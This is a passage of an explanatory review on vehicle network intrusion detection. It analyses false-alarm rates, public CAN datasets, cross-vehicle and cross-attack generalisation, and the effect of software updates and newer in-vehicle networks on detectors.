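A detector that classifies windows of frames makes fewer decisions than one that classifies every frame, so the same false-positive rate produces fewer false alarms. With separate windows of 100 frames, the detector makes 72,000 decisions an hour, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 72 false alarms instead of the 7,200 from classifying every frame. To raise only one false alarm an hour, it would need a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports what the detector classified and how often.

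### Thousands of false alarms at 98.6% precision

Blevins and colleagues were among the early researchers to do this conversion. In 2021 they compared four timing detectors on ROAD, a set of recordings that Oak Ridge National Laboratory made with a real car on rollers. The counting rule did best, with a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 99.2% on 1,588,263 frames, or about 12.3 minutes of traffic.

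They mistakenly report 1,821 false alarms a minute. A precision of 98.6% means that 1.4% of the alarms were false, but they multiplied this 1.4% by the number of frames instead of the number of alarms. Their own counts imply about 870 false alarms, or 70 a minute, which is still more than 4,200 an hour.

The high precision is also due in large part to the high share of forged frames in the test. The same counts imply that nearly 4% of the frames were forged and that the false-positive rate was about 0.057%. If only one frame in a million were forged, a detector with the same false-positive rate and recall would have a precision of 0.17%, or one real alarm in nearly 600.

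The detector might do better in ordinary driving. The test used recordings of fabrication attacks, and some of the 870 errors may be genuine frames whose timing looked odd because of forged frames nearby. A fairer test would use traffic without attacks. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020), which introduced ROAD, suggests using the dataset's attack-free recordings for this purpose, since they include harmless actions such as reversing and opening the doors. But a car on rollers doesn't meet potholes, ice or other vehicles, so these recordings probably leave out some of the events most likely to cause false alarms.

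The recordings are also too short to demonstrate a very low false-alarm rate. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) uses ROAD attack recordings that contain 1,501,845 harmless frames, or about 12.5 minutes of traffic at 2,000 frames a second. A single false alarm in that time would correspond to nearly five an hour. If a detector raised no false alarms on these n harmless frames, we could say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/n per frame, or about 14 false alarms an hour.

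By the same rule, showing that a detector raises less than one false alarm an hour takes three hours of clean traffic without a false alarm. Showing that it raises less than one a year, in a car driven an hour a day, takes about 1,100 such hours. The entire ROAD dataset, including attacks, lasts about three and a half hours.

### Newer counts

Kidmose and Meng (2023), in *can-logic*, estimate that a car's network carries a million messages every five to ten minutes. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would then give 600 to 1,200 false alarms an hour. They consider even 0.004%, one of the lowest rates they found in the literature, unacceptable because it would give at least 240 an hour. They think a driver who got false alarms every ten minutes would probably switch the detector off or learn to ignore it. These figures, like the ones above, are converted from laboratory rates, not counted in cars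 on the road.

*Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still describes high false-positive rates as a serious limit on the usefulness of vehicle detectors, and proposes two rules to reduce them. One learns the normal payload length of each message, and the other learns which fields are constants, counters, values from a short list or sensor readings. Pollicino and colleagues have released their code for eight timing detectors and a new data set, so anyone with a long enough recording of normal driving could count the false alarms from all eight.

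There seems to be no public count of false alarms per hour or per kilometre for products already in cars. The closest figure comes from a sales argument, PlaxidityX's *IDS False Positives* (2025), which says that on average about 80% of alerts from first-generation vehicle detectors are false. The company sells a competing product and describes its own false-positive rate as "near-zero" in one passage and as zero in another. It bases this on customers' internal data and on independent studies that it doesn't name.

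The 80% is the share of alerts that are false, so it can't be converted into false alarms per hour. A product that raises five alerts a year and one that raises 5,000 a day could both have this rate. The figure also implies that one alert in five is real, which is surprisingly many given how few attacks on cars are on record. The company may count an owner's tampering or a mechanic's tool as a real detection, but it gives no definition.

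PlaxidityX estimates that false alarms would cost an extra $1.5 million to $2.3 million for a fleet of 500,000 cars over 15 years, or roughly $3 to $5 a car, but the components of its estimate add up to more. Wasted analyst time alone, at $100,000 to $250,000 a year, would total $1.5 million to $3.75 million, and mobile data and cloud storage would add at least another $1.25 million. Either total is small for a carmaker. Analysts overlooking a real attack among the false alarms would probably do more harm, but PlaxidityX doesn't estimate that loss.

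### Raising the threshold

Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers recall. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the two extremes. A detector that flags everything has a recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, and one that flags nothing has 0% for both. Every useful threshold lies between these extremes.

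How much recall this costs depends on how far apart the scores of normal and hostile frames are. In an invented example, the scores of normal frames follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of hostile frames follow the same curve around a mean of 4:

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Recall per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 7,200 | 82% |
| 5.14 | 1 | 13% |

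A detector with a recall of 13% can still detect an attack, because an attack usually involves many frames. If the detector had an independent 13% chance of catching each forged frame, it would catch at least one of 20 forged frames 94% of the time. But forged frames tend to resemble one another, so a detector that misses one may well miss them all.

Kidmose and Meng think it is worth missing more attacks to avoid false alarms. Most cars today have no detector, so one that catches some attacks without bothering the driver is still an improvement. They looked for signs that should practically never occur in normal traffic, such as an identifier that the car doesn't use, or the same identifier more than twice in a row, which they had never seen in attack-free recordings. These signs help detect floods, random frames and crude replays. A well-timed masquerade would show neither sign, so this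 strategy is likely to miss the attacks that are hardest to catch by any other means.

### Waiting for more evidence

A detector can also wait for, say, three suspicious frames in a row before it raises an alarm. Two of the four detectors that Blevins and colleagues tested did this.

If errors were independent, raising an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame, the chance of three errors in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 7.2 million frames an hour, that is about one false alarm every 139 hours.

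The rule delays detection and lowers recall. If forged speed frames arrive 50 ms apart, waiting for the third adds 100 ms. For an identifier that appears every five seconds, like the slowest regular ones in Cho and Shin's Camry, it adds ten seconds. If the detector has a 90% chance of flagging each forged frame, independently of the others, it flags three given frames in a row only 73% of the time.

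Office IT systems face the same choice between acting on an alarm and waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive because so few are real, while ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. It proposes a policy that sets how long to wait before responding. An office can often watch a suspicious user for a while before acting, but a car with forged brake messages on its bus may have less than a second.

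### Merging repeated alarms

Carmakers' standard software has ways to thin out alarms after a detector has raised them. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) describe a manager program that collects security events inside an ECU and passes on only those that get through a chain of filters. Two of these filters matter most here:

- The aggregation filter merges all events of one type within a set interval into a single report, with a count of how many there were.
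- The threshold filter drops events until their number within an interval reaches a set level. AUTOSAR's reason for it is that normal operation can trigger some events regularly, so only an unusual number of them is worth reporting.

If the car's 7,200 false alarms an hour are spread evenly and the aggregation interval is ten seconds, each interval contains 20 false alarms, which the filter combines into one report. The filter therefore produces 360 reports an hour, all of them false.

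Merging can also hide a real alarm. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform*, the merged report keeps the details of only the first or last event in the interval. If a real alarm of the same type arrives in between, the count rises from 20 to 21 and the details of the attack are lost. The filter also forwards nothing until the interval ends, so an attack may be reported up to ten seconds late. That delay may not matter to an analyst at headquarters, but it rules out any quick reaction that depends on the report.

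A threshold of 50 events per interval would suppress almost all reports from this car, but it would also suppress reports of an attack that added fewer than 30 alarms in ten seconds. Finally, the manager can cap how many reports it sends in a given time and drop the rest, but a burst of false alarms may then use up the allowance just before a real one arrives.

### False alarms that come together

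The estimate of one false alarm every 139 hours depends on errors being independent, and in a car they almost certainly aren't. Blevins and colleagues' counting rule uses the last six frames with a given identifier, so consecutive decisions share five frames, and a single disturbance can affect several decisions in a row. A skid or a failing sensor also produces unusual traffic for seconds at a time, and a detector that wasn't trained on such traffic is likely to flag a lot of it.

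As an invented example, suppose that a detector makes no errors in ordinary driving but wrongly flags half of the frames on slippery corners, where the car spends 7.2 seconds of each hour. At 2,000 frames a second, the detector checks 14,400 frames on those corners and raises 7,200 false alarms. Over the whole hour, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the same as before.

Now the detector waits for three suspicious frames in a row. Even if each frame on a slippery corner has a separate 50% chance of a flag, three in a row have a chance of 0.5³, or one in eight:

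| How the errors fall | False-positive rate per frame | False alarms per hour after the three-in-a-row rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at any time | 0.1% | 0.0072 |
| Only on slippery corners | 0.1% | about 1,800 |

The rule removes three-quarters of the false alarms instead of nearly all, and the calculation that assumed independence is wrong by a factor of 250,000. There appears to be no published measurement of how closely false alarms cluster in moving cars, so nobody outside the industry can say which row is more accurate.

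Merging alarms, by contrast, works best when they are clustered. If all 7,200 false alarms fall within one 7.2-second skid, a ten-second aggregation filter reduces them to one or two reports an hour, compared with 360 if they are evenly spread. A carmaker therefore needs to know when a detector makes its errors as well as how many it makes, but a false-positive rate gives only the total.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from clean recordings. The rule that three hours without an error show a rate below one an hour assumes that errors are independent. The detector in the worked case would raise no false alarms in a three-hour recording made on dry roads, but it would raise them once there was frost.

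## Do laboratory results hold for other vehicles and attacks?

Laboratory results often don't hold for other vehicles and attacks. A detector can score almost perfectly on recordings from one car and no better than guessing on recordings from another. The difference comes partly from the cars and partly from flaws in the recordings and in how researchers score detectors.

### The public data sets

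Few researchers have a car they can attack safely, so most test on the same few public recordings. The Oak Ridge team that made ROAD examined the older data sets in *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* and found significant limitations in every one. *CrySyS dataset of CAN traffic logs containing fabrication and masquerade attacks* (Gazdag, Ferenc and Buttyán, 2023) provides recordings of a car in ordinary traffic, with attacks added later. *can-train-and-test* (Lampe and Meng, 2023) covers four vehicles, with comparable attacks on each.

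| Data set | Traffic | Attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | Kia Soul, 1 h 8 min | Floods, random frames, "impersonation" | No labels on forged frames; unreliable start times |
| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata, 7 h 38 min | Floods, random frames, false gear and engine speed | Car parked during attacks but driven for normal traffic |
| SynCAN (2019) | Computer-generated signals, 24 h 45 min | Fabrication, suspension, masquerade | No real car and no raw frames |
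| Eindhoven (2019) | Opel Astra, Renault Clio and a test bench, 1 h 43 min | Several kinds, including suspension and diagnostic messages | Nearly all attacks edited into the recordings |
| ROAD (2020) | One undisclosed car, 3 h 27 min | Random frames, targeted fabrication, masquerade | Attacks only on rollers; masquerades partly artificial |
| CrySyS (2023) | One car, 2 h 34 min of normal driving | False road speed and engine speed | Fabrication on a test bench; masquerades edited in |
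| can-train-and-test (2023) | Three Chevrolets and a Subaru, 193 million frames | Nine kinds | No attacks that silence the genuine sender |

According to the OTIDS documentation, two of the three attacks begin about 250 seconds into the recording, but the Oak Ridge team found forged frames from the start. A detector trained on those first 250 seconds as normal traffic would learn to treat hostile traffic as normal. The Oak Ridge team advises against using OTIDS for most purposes.

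Car-Hacking seems to be the most popular of these data sets, and *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* still lists it among the most widely used. Its makers attacked the car while it was parked with the engine running, but recorded about 500 seconds of normal traffic on the road. An anomaly detector trained on the drive may raise alarms in the attack recordings because the car is standing still. A supervised classifier that gets its harmless examples from the drive may learn to recognise a parked car rather than an attack. Each attack recording also has a long silence near the end, 22 seconds in one and around 50 minutes in the other three, probably because the idle car went into standby. Researchers can cut out the silence, but that doesn't remove the difference between parked and moving traffic.

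The attacks in the Car-Hacking dataset are also very easy to detect. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* describes a crude rule that checks for a new identifier, an identifier that dominates the traffic, or a byte that never changes. The rule gets an F1 above 0.99 on all four attacks. A neural network that scores 0.999 on the same recordings may have learned little more than these three checks.

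SynCAN includes subtler attacks, such as a signal that drifts slowly from its true value. But its designers describe the artificial traffic as somewhat "cleaner" than real traffic, and they provide no separate attack-free recordings for measuring false positives.

ROAD is more realistic because the researchers checked what each attack did to the car. However, they had to conceal the car's model, so they removed diagnostic messages and replaced three kinds of identifiers with a filler message: those whose frames never change, those with no fixed interval, and those sent less than once every ten seconds. Tests on ROAD therefore leave out much of the irregular traffic that might cause false alarms in a real car.

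The CrySyS data set's 1,248 attacked recordings all come from 26 drives in one car. The recorded traffic is also fairly light, with 18 identifiers and about 600 frames a second. Gazdag and colleagues imitated masquerade attacks by changing only the speed or engine-speed values in a recording. In a moving car, other ECUs might react to a false speed, and their reactions would appear on the bus. An edited recording can't show whether these reactions would make the attack easier or harder to detect.

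### Five methods on seven data sets

In June 2026, Koltai and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They rebuilt five detectors from the literature, trained them only on normal traffic and tested them on the first six data sets in the table above and on DAGA, a set of recordings from a Volvo V40.

Three of the detectors work on raw frames: the n-gram detector, the association-rule detector and the one-class support vector machine (SVM). Koltai and colleagues tested these three on attacks that add frames to the traffic. The table gives their MCC:

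| Data set | Association rules | N-grams | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Eindhoven, Opel Astra | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Eindhoven, test bench | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Eindhoven, Renault Clio | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Car-Hacking | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| CrySyS | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DAGA | 0.56 | 0.996 | 0.10 |
| ROAD | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

The n-gram detector's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items it correctly lets through) falls from 99.81% on DAGA to 55.60% on ROAD, barely above the 50% that guessing would get. The SVM does much better on ROAD, with an MCC of 0.93, than on DAGA, where its MCC is 0.10.

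Each method did well on the data its own designers had used. The designers of the n-gram detector collected DAGA, and the other two methods were first tested on Car-Hacking. The n-gram detector did best on DAGA, the association rules on the Renault data, and the SVM on ROAD, so a paper that used only one data set could make any of the three look best.

The data sets differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a particular drop. The Opel and the Renault are easier to compare because the researchers in Eindhoven applied the same attacks to both. The association-rule detector's F1 was 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault, a difference that Koltai and colleagues attribute to the cars' normal traffic. The SVM's F1 varied much less, at 79% and 85%. Two cars are too few to show how large such differences usually are, but they do show that a detector that works well on one car may not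 work well on another.

The other two detectors, CANet and CANShield, use decoded signals, and Koltai and colleagues tested them on attacks that change values without adding frames. These results matter most for masquerades:

| Data set | CANet, MCC | CANShield, MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SynCAN | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ROAD | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| CrySyS | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Both did well on artificial traffic and much worse on traffic from real cars. Koltai and colleagues suspect that SynCAN, the artificial dataset, is too simple because it has only a few signals, which behave alike. CANet's single compressed description may work for a small, uniform set of signals but fail for the more varied ones in a real car.

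### Results by type of attack

Koltai and colleagues also grouped the attacks into seven families and combined the results from different data sets. These are the F1 scores of the three frame-level detectors, in per cent:

| Attack family | Association rules | N-grams | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 86.1 | 40.7 | 94.2 |
| Random frames | 79.0 | 14.6 | 43.1 |
| Forged frames with a chosen identifier | 65.2 | 29.0 | 90.4 |
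| Manipulated signal values | 69.7 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| Diagnostic messages | 53.2 | 20.4 | 50.3 |
| Replayed frames | 50.7 | 26.3 | 2.7 |
| Suspension | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Suspension attacks have the lowest average score, followed by replay attacks. Replayed frames are hard to recognise from their content because they were once genuine. All three methods seem badly suited to noticing missing frames, so a car using one of them would also need a timing rule to detect suspension attacks.

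A detector designed for subtle attacks can miss crude ones. The detector from *Behavioral Residualization* models each identifier separately. On Car-Hacking, it caught 99.9% of the windows with false engine-speed frames but only 1% of the windows in the flooding attack, which used an identifier that had no normal behaviour to compare with. Attacks with the same name can also differ a lot in difficulty. The detector caught 98% of the windows with random frames on Car-Hacking but only 34% on ROAD.

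### High scores from poor detectors

The association-rule detector's MCC of 0 on OTIDS came with a balanced accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 79.58%. Flagging everything would give exactly these scores if about 66% of the windows contained attacks. In 1,000 windows, there would then be 661 true positives, 339 false positives and no false negatives:

F1 = 2 × 661 / (2 × 661 + 339) = 0.796

Scoring by window can push F1 even higher. Koltai and colleagues used one-second windows of about 1,600 frames and counted a window as an attack if it contained at least one forged frame. If 1% of frames were forged and spread evenly through the recording, every window would contain about 16 forged frames and count as an attack. A detector that flags everything would then have an F1 of 0.02 when scored by frame and 1.00 when scored by window.

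DAGA comes close to this extreme. With windows longer than one second, it has no harmless windows left. The shortage of harmless windows helps explain the SVM's odd results on DAGA, an F1 of 97.8% but an MCC of only 0.10. If all its scores come from the same set of counts, they imply that about 98% of the test items contained attacks and that the SVM flagged roughly 84% of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate is terrible, but it is based on very few harmless items, so the SVM's failure on DAGA is less certain than its MCC suggests.

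Some published scores are wrong. The widely cited paper on SAIDuCANT, a detector that checks message timing against a specification, swapped true positives and true negatives. Koltai and colleagues, who had planned to include SAIDuCANT as a sixth detector, had to rebuild it and recalculate its scores to find the error. A reader can sometimes catch this mistake more easily by checking whether true positives and false negatives add up to the number of attacks in the data.

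### Did the comparison treat the detectors fairly?

Koltai and colleagues ran the detectors mostly with default settings and avoided tuning them for each data set, reasoning that a product that needs careful adjustment for every new car would be hard to use. But the lack of tuning may make some methods look worse than they are.

To check this, they tried other settings for CANet and CANShield on ROAD and CrySyS, and described the gains as minor. That seems fair for CANet, but it seems to understate the gain for CANShield on ROAD, where the best setting raised the MCC from 0.50 to 0.68. The tuned version still missed 44% of the attacks, and no setting raised CANShield's MCC on CrySyS above 0.20.

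The choice of thresholds has the opposite effect. For detectors that produce a score, Koltai and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on each test. This required knowing which items were attacks, which a carmaker wouldn't know in advance. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for ordinary computers, counts this practice as data snooping.

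Choosing the best threshold may raise F1 considerably. CANet reached an F1 of 0.31 on CrySyS with the best threshold, but never more than 0.07 in the search for better settings, which used a fixed percentile as the threshold. The two runs may differ in other ways, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

Neither problem undermines the main finding that the ranking of the methods changes from one data set to another. Better tuning might raise the low scores, and fairly chosen thresholds would lower some of the scores for CANet and CANShield, but neither change seems likely to make the ranking the same on every data set.

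### Moving a trained detector to another car

Koltai and colleagues appear to have retrained each detector on normal traffic from each data set, so they tested whether a method works on other cars after retraining. Without retraining, detecting attacks on another car is much harder, because identifiers and payloads mean different things in different car models.

*Behavioral Residualization* tested this with four data sets. It set the detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on one data set, then ran the detector unchanged on another. In every pair tested, the detector flagged all the harmless traffic in the second data set.

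Detectors did somewhat better when moved between related cars. A Hyundai Sonata and a Kia Soul share 22 identifiers, and a detector moved between them still caught 94% to 98% of attacks. But it also flagged 25% to 47% of harmless windows, far too many for use on the road. The Chevrolet Spark shares only two or three identifiers with the other cars, and the false-positive rate with that car was again 100%.

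Recalibrating the detector with the new car's normal traffic raised F1 to between 0.66 and 0.88 on three of the data sets, but only to 0.15 on the fourth. The researchers also built a model that ignores identifiers, hoping it would transfer more easily. Its average F1 over 30 combinations of training and test data was 0.14, which they consider too weak to be useful.

A carmaker has test cars of every model, so it can calibrate a detector for each. Calibration is harder for a device that owners plug in themselves. The device would have to learn from traffic in the owner's car, as the Raspberry Pi used by Blevins and colleagues did, and nobody could be sure that this traffic was free of attacks.

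### Known and unknown vehicles

Lampe and Meng designed can-train-and-test to separate the effect of a new vehicle from that of a new attack. Each of its four parts has one training set and four test sets. The first test set has a vehicle and attacks from the training set. The second has a new vehicle, the third has new attacks, and the fourth has both.

In 2023 they ran 18 standard machine-learning models on this data, most of them supervised, without tuning them thoroughly. One ran out of time. These are the average F1 scores for the first part of the data set:

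| | Known attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| New vehicle | 0.42 | 0.45 |

In Lampe and Meng's tests, scores were lowest for the new vehicle with familiar attacks, although they had expected the new vehicle with new attacks to be hardest. They suggested that new vehicles might therefore be more disruptive than new attacks.

The averages can't support that conclusion, because they seem to mix two different kinds of F1. In one test, a linear SVM and a clustering method called BIRCH had the same accuracy, 97.84%, but the SVM's F1 was 0 and BIRCH's was 0.97. The SVM's score covers only attacks. BIRCH's appears to be an average over attacks and harmless frames, weighted by how common each is. About 2.16% of the frames in that test were hostile, so a detector that never raised an alarm would get:

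F1 for harmless frames = 2 × 0.9784 / (1 + 0.9784) = 0.989

weighted F1 = 0.9784 × 0.989 + 0.0216 × 0 = 0.968

BIRCH's precision, recall and F1 match those of a detector that never raises an alarm. They also match, apart from rounding, in the two tests with a new vehicle, where BIRCH had the highest F1 of all the models.

Recall gives a clearer picture for the models whose scores cover only attacks. Here are four of them:

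| Model | Known vehicle, known attacks | New vehicle, known attacks | Known vehicle, new attacks | New vehicle, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 31% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Linear SVM | 33% | 3.6% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Decision tree | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Extra trees | 30% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

These models caught at most a third of the attacks they had trained for, and almost none once either the vehicle or the attacks changed. The differences between the last three columns are too small to show which change is worse. The models are also simple and date from 2023, so the table is weak evidence about what better detectors could do. The four-way design is still good, and a later study could use it with a single, clearly defined score.

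### Testing on the same recording

Many researchers cut one recording into windows, shuffle them, train on most and test on the rest. This makes the test too easy because many test windows closely resemble neighbouring windows in the training data. Suppose each window contains 100 frames and starts one frame after the previous one, so neighbours share 99 frames. If 20% of the windows are randomly chosen for the test, the chance that both neighbours of a test window are also in the test is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows have at least one near-copy in the training data.

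*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, reports that shuffling can substantially inflate F1, and that larger windows increase the effect. Training on the earlier part of the recording and testing on the later part removes most of the overlap. *ST-GAT* (2026), which proposes a detector for computer networks, removes the rest by using windows that don't overlap.

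Other clues can leak into a test. If researchers record normal traffic one day and attacks the next, a model can tell them apart by the date. Lampe and Meng prevented this by resetting the clock in every recording to 1 January 2022 while keeping the gaps between frames.

The best measurements of how much shuffling matters come from research on smart grids rather than vehicles. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), the model that made the most use of the order of events had the highest score on shuffled data, 0.99, but its score fell by 0.12 in a stricter test, more than any other model's. Detectors that read long stretches of CAN traffic might show a similar drop. In the same study, another model's scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across eight time-ordered splits, so a single split can give a misleadingly high score even when the data is kept in time order.

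*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares the cost of a time-ordered split with the cost of new attacks on an ordinary computer network. Each figure is the share of attacks detected:

| Model | Known attacks, random split | Known attacks, split by time | Attack types left out of training, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.5% | 76% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 100% | 99.8% | 40% |
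| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 26% |

Splitting the data by time lowered these models' scores by less than four percentage points, while new types of attack lowered them by between 24 and 74 points. If car networks are similar, a supervised detector that passes a careful time-ordered test on familiar attacks could still miss most new ones.

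## What happens when the vehicle's software or network changes?

A detector can also fail on the car it was trained for if that car changes. A harmless change made after training can look like an attack, and software updates can cause abrupt changes. Newer cars also use networks for which most detectors have no model.

### Why a model of normal traffic ages

A software update may add identifiers, send frames at new intervals or rearrange payloads. Optional equipment also changes the traffic, as a car with parking radar carries frames that the basic model lacks. A replacement ECU has its own quartz crystal and voltage levels, so a detector that fingerprints senders may flag a repair as a masquerade attack.

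Traffic also varies when nobody has modified the car. In *Protecting vehicles from cyberattacks*, Rajapaksha (2024) counted the frames in each minute of attack-free recordings. One identifier appeared about 6,000 times in some minutes and 3,600 in others. The counts for several other identifiers fell by about the same proportion, so the ratios between them hardly changed. A detector trained only on the busier minutes might flag the quieter ones.

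Voltages also change over time. *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification* (2019) describes gradual and sudden changes, and proposes comparing a detector's current confidence in identifying senders with its confidence when it was new. A lasting drop suggests that the voltage profiles are out of date.

### One update, two detectors

Suppose an update improves a car's collision warning. The new version needs fresher speed readings, so the car sends the speed frame every 20 ms instead of every 50 ms. The frame also now encodes speed in steps of 0.05 km/h instead of 0.1 km/h, so 50 km/h is encoded as 1,000 instead of 500.

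A timing detector with the half-gap rule raises an alarm when two speed frames arrive less than 25 ms apart. After the update, every gap is shorter than that, so the detector raises 50 false alarms a second, or 180,000 an hour. The counting rule also fails. Six frames used to span 250 ms, and the rule raises an alarm when they span less than 175 ms, but they now span 100 ms. To fix this, the carmaker only has to replace one stored interval.

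If the update had slowed the frame to one every 100 ms, the half-gap rule would have raised no false alarms, but it would have become less sensitive. A forged frame that arrived 40 ms after a genuine one would violate the correct minimum gap of 50 ms but not the old one of 25 ms. An outdated detector can therefore miss attacks without any sign of a fault.

If an update halves the step size used to encode speed, a payload detector that still decodes with the old one reads 100 km/h when the wheel sensors measure 50. An autoencoder would probably reconstruct a much lower speed and raise an alarm. At a standstill both readings are zero, so the car could pass a workshop check and raise alarms only on the road. A carmaker can correct the step size in the decoder without retraining the autoencoder. A detector that works on raw bytes has no step size to correct and needs new training data.

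Some updates change how the car behaves without changing the format of any frame. If new software lets the car steer itself back into its lane, the steering angle may change while the driver's hands are still. The detector has to learn this new behavior from recordings, because new signal definitions don't describe it.

### From many ECUs to a few central computers

Carmakers are also changing where the computing happens. In the traditional layout, each function has its own ECU. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes the move to a zonal layout, in which a few powerful zone controllers each connect the sensors and motors in one part of the car, whatever their function. This layout shortens the wiring. The zone controllers exchange data with one another and with a central computer. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes the network that links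 them as a high-speed Ethernet backbone.

A detector on the central computer would have far more processing power than one on an ordinary ECU, but it can examine only the traffic that reaches it, and a zone controller may keep some local messages within its zone. A detector in a zone controller cannot examine data from sensors wired directly to the central computer, an option that *Deterministic Task Scheduling in In-Vehicle Networks for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) considers. If two functions that used to run on separate ECUs move to the same computer, they can exchange data in its memory, where no network detector can read it.

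Zonal cars may still use CAN. For *CarDS*, Hellemans, Hamborg and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic from a 2020 electric car with ten CAN buses and six automotive Ethernet buses. In just over nine hours, they collected 397 million CAN messages (about 12,100 a second) and 181 million Ethernet messages (about 5,500 a second). A detector monitoring one CAN bus would cover only a small part of this traffic.

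### What the newer networks change

Khandelwal and Shreejith report that CAN and CAN FD are still the most widely used networks in cars. CAN XL is the next member of the same family. 10BASE-T1S is a form of automotive Ethernet in which several devices share one pair of wires, as on a CAN bus. In switched Ethernet, each cable connects two devices, and switches pass each packet towards its destination.

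| Network | Top data rate | Largest payload | Where a detector can listen | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical CAN | 1 Mbit/s | 8 bytes | Anywhere on the bus | None built in, and little room to add it |
| CAN FD | 8 Mbit/s | 64 bytes | Anywhere on the bus | None built in, but more room |
| CAN XL | About 20 Mbit/s | 2,048 bytes | Anywhere on the bus | Optional (CANsec, still in development) |
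| 10BASE-T1S | 10 Mbit/s | 1,500 bytes | Anywhere on the bus | Optional (MACsec) |
| Switched Ethernet | 100 Mbit/s or more | 1,500 bytes | At a switch or at either end of a cable | Optional (MACsec) |

If a vehicle's messages are encrypted, a detector without the key can still measure their timing and length but can't read their contents. It can't check, for example, whether the reported vehicle speed matches the wheel speed. A carmaker can give its own detector the key, but a device that an owner plugs in would probably have to rely on timing.

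Serag and colleagues expect shared buses to remain dominant because switched networks need much more wiring, and wiring is already the third-heaviest part of a car, after the engine and chassis. Kim and Jeong (2026) say in *X-SPUR* that Ethernet is rapidly replacing CAN as the backbone. Both could be right if cars use Ethernet between the main computers and cheaper buses to connect the sensors.

### Do CAN's weaknesses carry over?

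Serag and colleagues traced attacks on CAN to nine root causes, and the lack of effective defences to three more. Only two of the twelve, how CAN handles errors and how it samples bits, are unique to the CAN family. Others apply to any shared bus, such as every device being able to read and send on the same wires.

They then took 14 attacks that an intruder can carry out without breaking the network's own rules, and checked the standards of three newer networks for the same root causes:

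| Network | Likely to carry over | Unclear | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN FD | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CAN XL, error handling on | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CAN XL, error handling off | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 10BASE-T1S | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Imaginary ideal bus | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The ideal bus has private channels, guaranteed transmission times and keys that the network can quickly revoke. Six attacks still work on it because they depend on flaws in the ECUs or on access to them. In one of these attacks, a hijacked ECU reports false data, and the researchers still find no effective defence against it. Detectors that check whether readings are physically plausible would therefore be useful on any of these networks.

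Some newer networks also lack defences that CAN has. On CAN, a device can destroy a forged frame by forcing an error, or push a misbehaving ECU into the bus-off state. 10BASE-T1S has neither mechanism, so a detector that relies on either to stop an attack could only report it.

Serag and colleagues predicted these counts from reading the standards and did not try the attacks on the newer networks. They call their findings "only indicative", though they cite a later formal analysis of CAN XL that confirmed several of them.

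### Detectors for automotive Ethernet

Ethernet detectors must handle several protocols at once, including video streams, clock synchronisation and CAN frames carried inside Ethernet packets. Researchers have less public data for Ethernet than for CAN. *MDHP-Net* (2025) adds an open data set of attacks on SOME/IP, a protocol that a car's programs use to request services from one another.

Kim and Jeong's system, X-SPUR, treats packets as text. It converts up to 180 fields per packet into short units called tokens and trains a language model on harmless traffic to predict each token from the ones before it. The anomaly score starts from surprisal:

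surprisal = −ln P(token, given the earlier tokens)

A token with a predicted probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7. In one flooding attack, an unfamiliar port number had a surprisal of about 12, which means a probability of about six in a million. X-SPUR averages the surprisal of the top 3% and the top 5% of tokens in each window of ten packets, smooths both averages over 63 windows and compares them with the normal level for that protocol. Because each score comes from particular tokens, an analyst can see which fields caused an alarm.

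Kim and Jeong compared X-SPUR with AERO, an earlier detector that Jeong helped to develop, on two networks, and retrained both detectors for the second. Each result is an AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hostile window higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | TOW-IDS (test bench) | CarDS (electric car) |
|---|---|---|
| AERO | 0.9969 | 0.6239 |
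| X-SPUR | 0.9987 | 0.9923 |

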